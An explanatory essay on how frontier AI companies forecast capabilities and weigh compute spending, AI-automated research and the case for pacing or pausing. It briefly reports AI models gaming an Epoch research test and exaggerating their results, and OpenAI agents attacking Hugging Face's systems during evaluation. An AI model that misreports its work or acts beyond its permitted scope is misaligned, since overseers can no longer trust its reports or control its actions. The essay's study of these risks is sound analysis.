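# Ambitious capability forecasts and caution inside AI companies

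## What an AI company decides, and the two ways to be wrong

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These models can write software, draft documents, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training them and running them for customers takes compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity. A company has to order most of its compute before anyone knows what the next models will be able to do or how many people will pay for them. Its managers therefore base their plans on a capability forecast, a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date.

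Much of Anthropic's spending depends on such predictions. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. The company spent $2.4 billion serving customers and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future models. Roughly four-fifths of that combined spending therefore went toward products whose value could only be forecast.

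Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors are legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not specify how much revenue the company should give up for a given gain in safety.

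### Why managers expect rapid progress

Ambitious forecasts rest partly on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as compute, data and model size grow. In the standard form, a model's average error at predicting text falls as a power of its training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the broader claim that adding compute and training tasks brings predictable improvement in almost every mental ability that researchers can test. A company can use scaling laws to estimate part of the gain before it buys the chips. But they don't predict when a particular useful or dangerous ability will appear or what customers will pay for it, so forecasters have to estimate these separately.

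The other support is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides this work into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. People still chose the goal in this test, and Anthropic found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

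If the gaps closed, the result could be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable successor. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. People now use the term in a strict and a loose sense. In June Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said that AI had not reached this point and might never reach it. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was using it for AI's growing share of the work of building the next generation, and wrote that it had begun across the industry. People still set the direction in the loose sense, but they may not in the strict sense, where the supply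 of compute would largely determine the pace.

### Three decisions

A capability forecast matters most when a company decides how much compute to order, because it makes that decision furthest in advance. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). The research group Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI's president also testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Small forecasting errors grow quickly over such a lead time. A business that grows 10% a month is about 10 times larger after two years, while one that grows 15% a month is nearly 29 times larger. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said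 that slight changes in weekly or monthly growth compound, so a plan for a year or two ahead has to allow for very different results (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

The company must also decide how fast to train the next model. Training uses the same machines that serve paying customers, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A manager who expects the next model to take over much of the research has a reason to favour training, even if it means serving current customers somewhat less well. Working faster also makes it harder to check the work carefully. As Claude's output grew, Anthropic found that human review of code had become a bottleneck. A company in that position can wait for its reviewers, hire more, or let AI systems do more of the checking.

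The company then decides when to release the finished model, and to whom. It can now test the model, so it relies less on forecasts of the model's abilities. It still has to predict how soon a rival will offer something similar and how long outsiders will need to prepare. Release brings in revenue but exposes the model to misuse. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, which matters a good deal for what the different kinds of caution can achieve.

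### Forms of caution, from longer testing to a pause

The company's mildest option is to spend extra days or weeks testing for dangerous abilities and for flaws in its safeguards, and otherwise keep to its plan.

In a gated release, the company gives only selected users access to a model or to its most dangerous functions. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Mythos, which it described as too powerful to release publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. The concern had a concrete basis, since by Anthropic's account Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme. The difficulty shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. A gated release costs the company some sales but leaves it with some customers. A delayed release costs more, since nobody outside gets the model until the company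 has fixed a problem or strengthened its safeguards.

These measures control who can use a model, but they don't necessarily slow the development of the next one. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), objected in June that Anthropic, the leading laboratory, was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. He argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should bar its own staff from using it to advance the frontier.

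Pacing means slowing capability development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei describes it as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers intend.

The strongest measure is a pause, which halts the development of more capable models for a time. Anthropic wrote in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still arguing for a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if the June statement concerns an option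 for later and the November one concerns current policy, but the emphasis clearly changed.

Buying less compute is a different kind of caution. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he did not buy more if he thought such powerful systems were near. Amodei answered that the company could go bankrupt if demand arrived a year late. Buying less may also slow development, but it adds no safeguard to any model.

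### The costs of acting and of discounting

Managers can act on an ambitious forecast or discount it, and the forecast can turn out to be right or wrong. In the table, "acting" means ordering compute and training models as if progress will be rapid.

| | The forecast proves right | The forecast proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on it** | Money: capacity is ready when demand arrives. Market position: the company can serve its customers and train the next model. Safety: dangerous abilities arrive early, and safeguards must be ready as early. | Money: the company owes for capacity it cannot fill, and may fail. Market position: it may have to cut prices or spending while rivals do not. Safety: weaker models pose less danger, but a shortage of cash creates pressure to release early. |
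| **Discount it** | Money: the company loses sales and has to find capacity in a hurry. Market position: customers leave for rivals. Safety: safeguards may suit weaker models than the ones that arrive, and less careful companies may lead. | Money: little goes to waste. Market position: the company holds its ground or gains on overcommitted rivals. Safety: there is more time for testing, at little cost. |

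Anthropic came close to both expensive mistakes within a year. In spring 2026 it had too little compute. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis. Fortune (2026) reported that the shortage had pushed it into a partnership with a competitor, Elon Musk. Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Even a forecast as bold as tenfold growth can turn out to be too low.

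By October the exposure was in the opposite direction. Herrera and Kahn put Anthropic's future cloud purchases at a minimum of $475 billion, much of it owed regardless of usage, while many customers could cut back or leave with little or no notice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a total of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave about $800 billion. The figures differ partly because some include chip leases and others don't. Even the lowest is around ten times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, although the payments are spread over many years. The company has been reducing the mismatch by moving business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum spends, but in June those and similar contracts accounted for only about $10.8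 billion of future revenue.

A forecast can be right about capability and wrong about revenue, a distinction missing from the table's columns. In the February interview, which Ma reported, Amodei thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could exist within one to two years. He was much less sure when the revenue would follow, perhaps one or two years later, conceivably five. A company could predict the technology correctly and still end up in the top right-hand cell.

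The two errors are not equally bad. Buying too much is worse for the company's finances, because a business can usually survive a period of unmet demand but may not survive a debt it cannot pay. Axios reported that Amodei would rather lose customers in the short term than overbuy. For safety, the comparison tends to reverse. If a powerful model never arrives, the safeguards prepared for it waste some money and staff time, but a powerful model that arrives before its safeguards could do irreversible harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A manager can therefore consistently discount a forecast when signing a data-centre contract and use the same forecast without discounting it when planning safety work.

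### Ambitious forecasts and incautious conduct

It follows that belief in rapid progress and caution about it are separate dimensions. A person may hold both, either or neither.

The clearest example of both is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns of a real risk that automated AI research will push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing that research, but it does not ask for the slowdown itself.

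An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations makes the even bolder forecast that self-improving AI will cut the time needed to develop advanced models from months to seconds. But it argues for the opposite conclusion, that the race cannot slow down.

A person can just as coherently favor caution without holding the ambitious forecast. A security engineer who thinks AI progress is about to level off could still want gated releases, because Mythos Preview was finding vulnerabilities faster than people could patch them and would keep doing so even if no better model appeared. A product manager who also expects a plateau, but thinks existing safeguards are good enough, would hold neither view and might see no reason to delay a launch.

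Opposing a slowdown is also weak evidence that someone is indifferent to danger. Howard, in the remarks Willison quoted, rejects slowing recursive self-improvement and wants to open it up as widely as possible, partly because he thinks concentrating AI power in one company is itself dangerous. A company's stated worries are also weak evidence that it shows restraint. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, reading the S-1, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will pace development only if the rest of the industry does. Both descriptions could be accurate, and readers can't tell how cautious Anthropic is from the size of its forecasts. Its testing, its release decisions and how fast it trains new models are better evidence.

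## How long-range capability forecasts are made and how they have fared

A company cannot test a model it has not built, so its forecasters extrapolate from what they can measure now. They project the compute available for training, the length of the tasks that AI can finish and the productivity of the company's own researchers. People who use the models every day then judge whether the forecast looks right. Every step involves some guesswork, and the guess about how fast task length doubles can alone move the predicted date by two years.

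### Compute and better methods

Scaling laws cover only part of the calculation, because models also improve when researchers find better ways to train them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) combines both sources of improvement into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as much compute, and new methods make each unit of compute three times as useful, effective compute rises twelvefold.

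A company can tell from its hardware orders how much compute it will have over the next year or two. Algorithmic progress is harder to forecast because it depends on research that nobody has done yet and, increasingly, on how much of that research AI can do.

### Task length and the doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task that a system completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its set of tasks, the trend looked much steeper, at around tenfold a year according to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

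Suppose a company wants to know when AI's time horizon, the length of task it can finish with a 50% success rate, will reach a month's work, or about 160 hours. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the horizon for engineering tasks inside an AI company at about 1.5 hours in October 2025. Reaching 160 hours from there requires growth by a factor of about 107, or about 6.7 doublings, so the wait is 6.7 multiplied by the doubling time.

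| Assumed doubling time | Wait from October 2025 | AI finishes a month's work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 47 months | September 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 37 months | November 2028 |
| 4 months | 27 months | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 24 months | October 2027 |

Each month added to the doubling time postpones the date by almost seven months. An error in the starting point changes the date less. If the horizon in October 2025 was actually 3 hours, the forecast needs one fewer doubling, which brings the date forward by seven months on the slow trend and less than four on the fast one. The target matters a great deal. A forecaster who thinks that AI must handle a year's work (2,000 hours) before it can replace a researcher must add another 3.6 doublings, or about two years on the slow trend.

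These forecasts assume that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are easy to check, and Redwood Research guessed that horizons on engineering inside AI companies were only about half as long. Measuring the horizon has also become harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that the result depended heavily on choices its analysts had made.

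### Productivity figures and staff judgement

Companies also count what their researchers produce. In July, METR (2026) used Anthropic's figures for merged code to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers. Assuming that AI speeds up the writing of low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, METR arrived at a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66 times. It said the true figure might be lower because AI may write longer code than a person would for the same function, much of the extra code may be worth little, and researchers may produce some of it for fun.

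Staff judgement has a worse record. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. The speed-ups that Anthropic staff report have risen steeply since then. Redwood Research cites speed-ups of 20–40% from autumn 2025. For a later model, a LessWrong post by the user wunan quotes a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times among heavy users. According to Cotra, employees were informally reporting speed-ups of about 12 times by November 2026.

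METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The rise is probably real, given how much the models have improved, but the figure of 12 times is based on impressions rather than measurement.

### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy recommendations for a national AI plan, telling the government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The prediction draws on Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which adds that such a system can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting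 days or weeks on its own. The company could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Anthropic was inconsistent about how confident it was. In a blog post, it said it expected such systems by early 2027, but in the submission itself it said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei acknowledged in his essay that they might take much longer. Redwood Research concluded that a probability of about 50% was a fair reading of these statements.

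Redwood then tried to make the description testable. It interpreted powerful AI as AI that could do all or nearly all AI R&D without human help, at a rate comparable to human researchers. Such AI could also do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most fields, and could perform the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false.

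Waiting until then would leave little time to change plans, so Redwood also worked out what to expect along the way. It took *AI 2027*, a scenario by outside researchers in which automated AI research leads to superhuman systems, and shortened its schedule to about 60% of the original length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
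| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all the work | All or nearly all |

In the forecast, the task length rises from one working day in March 2026 to ten in June, doubling about every four weeks, far faster than any published trend. Full automation of AI R&D would follow in February 2027 and powerful AI in March.

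Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because METR's trend pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026, which falls short of fully automating engineering. It also doubted that partial automation would speed up progress enough to change this. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, so making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%. The last few skills that AI lacks could take a long time to acquire, and beating a decent engineer is easier than beating the best ones. Redwood thought powerful AI might take another one to four years even after AI had automated engineering.

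Redwood took most seriously the objection that AI had barely been able to do software work independently 18 months earlier. Progress may be much faster or slower than a trend fitted to such a short history suggests. Redwood therefore gave more weight to the possibility of very fast progress, but did not accept Anthropic's date.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said the company planned around these dates internally but "may be quite wrong about them". It isn't clear to what extent the dates were predictions rather than targets.

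OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day of human work. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that does useful work.

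People still directed much of the work. In the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition, but that definition is generous because it sets no success rate and allows human direction. OpenAI also judged its own result. The March 2028 goal will be just as hard to assess unless the company says beforehand what would count as failure.

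### Measurements of AI R&D automation

The most thorough outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free access to Anthropic's models.

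METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

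METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

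A doubling may be compatible with the factor of 12 that employees reported, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, researchers must improve algorithms three times as fast to double that growth without buying compute any faster. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

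Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour accounted for two-thirds, the range before adjusting for harder-to-find ideas would fall to about 3 to 5 times.

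OpenAI's evidence concerns individual tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks from researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

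*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a whole piece of research by itself. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet and told them to invent a better post-training technique. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement. That figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the technique slowing down training and excluded gains outside the task's scope, and even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

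Both models then exaggerated their results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models still did not fully match the paper, even though it was probably in their training data. Epoch compared the models with only one human invention, so a different one might have given a different score. The false reporting matters whatever the score, because it means a person has to check everything the models submit.

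These findings are more consistent than the headlines suggest. METR measured people and AI working together, while Epoch tested AI working without people. GPT-5.6 Sol could post-train a smaller model with known methods, but it could not invent a good new method. AI can therefore speed up a laboratory considerably while people still supply much of the judgement. A forecaster who treats the speed-up as proof of autonomy will set the date too early.

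### How the forecasts have done

Amodei also made a shorter-range forecast that can already be checked. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn, Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true. In May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company. Amodei was right that AI's share of coding would rise, but he expected it to reach 90% too soon, even for a company with strong reasons to use the technology.

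The deadline for the powerful-AI prediction is still some months away, and progress against Redwood's milestones is mixed. If Cotra's estimate of 10 times is even roughly right, researchers at Anthropic have already passed the fivefold speed-up that the schedule set for engineers in September. But AI is far behind schedule in working independently. By September it should have been completing most engineering tasks that take many months, but in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The comparison is across companies, and researchers may give agents their more awkward tasks, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

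AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, so they meet part of Anthropic's description. The description also includes similar ability in most other fields and reliable work over days or weeks. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but Redwood's 6% estimate now looks somewhat low. Redwood had said it would raise that estimate to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were working three times as fast and AI was usually finishing multi-week tasks. By autumn, engineers were probably working that fast, but there was little sign that AI was usually finishing multi-week tasks.

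Sceptics have made errors too. Redwood expected engineers to be working only about 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected overall AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate was about 2. If Anthropic's employees are working some ten times faster, Redwood was roughly right about how little that would speed up overall progress, but it expected engineers to reach that speed too late. In October 2025 Redwood judged that progress was about four months behind *AI 2027*, whereas Mowshowitz now puts it several months ahead.

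Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasts that were too conservative. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems written by experts. The best models solved about 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". A little over a month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the set. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said this was far better than his team had expected so soon. o3 may have solved mostly easier problems, so the result didn't directly refute Tao, but it did show that a very low score was not evidence that progress would be slow.

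Outsiders' forecasts may also be too cautious because outsiders see the evidence late. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could take the recent acceleration for a single jump that came with Anthropic's release of Mythos. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Company staff see those models months earlier, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, although they also have more to gain from being believed.

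### Whether the forecasts are marketing

Many critics treat these predictions as advertising. A company that says it will soon build a "country of geniuses" attracts investors, employees and customers, and it can later withdraw the date with little harm to itself. This charge can be partly tested, because a company that was only promoting itself would claim more in public than it believed in private, avoid staking money on the forecast and hide results that made its systems look weak.

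Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows an unusual comparison of public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

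The public had therefore heard a more modest account than the private evidence supported. That is the opposite of hype, but it doesn't prove candour. Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling, so in August the company had a reason to keep the number below two. By early November, Cotra notes, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. A company may well want to sound ambitious to investors and restrained in a risk report.

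The evidence at OpenAI is also mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the September figures appeared three days after the company launched GPT-6 Astra, which was convenient timing for a story about rapid progress. On the same day, Pachocki published his own warning, in which he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A company seeking publicity might talk about danger to make its product sound powerful, but it would be unlikely to ask for binding rules on itself unless it doubted they would ever be imposed. OpenAI also published the human interventions in September and the 75% failure rate in November, neither of which helps to sell agents.

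Spending is harder to dismiss as being for show. Anthropic must pay for much of the compute it has ordered even if demand is lower than expected, so its contracts show that its managers expect valuable models and heavy use. But revenue from a model much weaker than Nobel-level AI might cover the bill, so the contracts don't show that anyone expects Nobel-level AI by a particular month.

The companies' forecasts are weakest on precision. Anthropic expressed different degrees of confidence in the same forecast, and when Redwood looked in autumn 2025 for the company's predictions for early 2026, it found only Amodei's remark about code. Redwood asked Anthropic to make such predictions and to admit openly if its main forecast fails. Anthropic's response in mid-2027 will be better evidence of its good faith than another confident forecast would be.

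On balance, the record suggests that the companies sincerely believe their forecasts rather than making them up, although the belief is also useful to them. They could still be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had no product to sell, yet they believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

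## Why the same forecast supports both speed and delay

In January 2026 Amodei, who thought powerful AI might be close, advised governments to adopt only limited rules until they had stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, although he still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His forecast was no less ambitious, but he now saw more danger and thought researchers could do more with extra time.

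Both judgements matter even to a company without rivals, which would still have to decide whether to release a finished model or keep testing it, and whether to train the next model or study the last one. Rivals who do not wait add to the disadvantages of delay.

### The cost of making people wait

People who favour speed point out that people could die because of a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

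This argument is stronger against a long delay than against a short one. At 170,000 a day, about 5 million people die each month, or 0.06% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its release, a month's delay that cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than it lost. If that chance is several per cent, a month of useful testing could plausibly reduce it by that much. A month in which nobody learns anything would add the deaths without reducing the risk.

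### Learning from use

AI companies often release models in stages, watch what goes wrong and correct it before the next release. This practice, called iterative deployment, is based on the idea that a company's own testers cannot anticipate everything millions of users will do.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) worked out when such a policy makes sense. In his model, society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. People discover its harms only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

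Suppose an AI model has a 20% chance of being harmful, and that it brings a benefit of 100 per period if it is harmless and a loss of 500 per period if it is harmful. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of −20 in the first period, by the end of which everyone knows whether it is harmful. If the company can withdraw a harmful model, the second period has an expected value of 80, for a total of 60. If the company cannot withdraw it, the second period has an expected value of −20 again, for a total of −40.

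Gans also finds that a limited first release can be best when nobody can undo a release. If the chance of harm in this example is 18%, an irreversible release to everyone is worth −16. Releasing the model first to 45% of users, and to the rest only if no harm appears, is worth about 11, assuming the chance of noticing harm equals the share of users with access. A gated release can therefore also be a way to learn about harm while exposing fewer users to it.

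Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people can notice and partly correct. Some failures are too large to correct this way. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and learned that their forecast was wrong only when the test produced 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

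Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that AI companies have had smaller warnings. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei notes that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The companies did learn something from a minor incident, as iterative deployment is meant to allow. But the attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating the agents, so waiting longer before a public release would not have prevented it.

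### Strong models and careful developers

Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need strong models to work on. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents this argument fairly. Findings from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models may be able to do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing capability research also slows safety research.

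Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The need for strong models is thus a reason to move quickly at first and slow down later, and the dispute is over when to slow down.

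Time with a strong model helps only if a company uses that time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to OpenAI, which planned to build an automated researcher that would help align later models. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024 and reportedly broke its promise to give the work 20% of its compute.

Anthropic says it works at the frontier because a careful developer does more good there than by staying out. Amodei argues that if nobody built the technology, people would lose its benefits, and that if only some held back, authoritarian powers could end up controlling it. A careful company that succeeds commercially can also make others compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

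Much of this depends on how rivals respond. But a company that is ahead can also take some time for precautions without having to persuade anyone. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. A company that always uses its lead to train the next model sooner gains no extra time for precautions, however careful it intends to be.

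### The value of waiting

The case for delay is strongest when a company can learn something before taking an irreversible step. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general principle in 1974, using the example of developing natural areas. A developer who waits can still build on a wilderness later, but cannot restore it after building. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone indifferent to risk.

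The same reasoning applies to a model that is ready for release. Suppose releasing it has a value of 100 if the model is safe and −500 if it is unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so a company that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing would release.

Now suppose the company can first run a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and never rejects a safe one. The chance of releasing an unsafe model falls from 10% to 2%, and the expected value rises from 40 to 0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 80. The test is therefore worth running if the test and the delay together reduce that value by less than 40. If the test catches no unsafe models, it won't change the company's decision, so the delay has no benefit.

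Other assumptions change the value of the test a great deal:

| Change to the example | Best choice without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release: 40 | 80 | 40 |
| The test also rejects 10% of safe models | Release: 40 | 71 | 31 |
| The company can undo most of the harm, so an unsafe release costs 50 | Release: 85 | 89 | 4 |
| Outsiders bear four-fifths of the harm, and the company counts only its own share | Release: 80 | 88 | 8 |
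| The chance that the model is unsafe is 50% | Withhold: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit and harm both double | Release: 80 | 160 | 80 |

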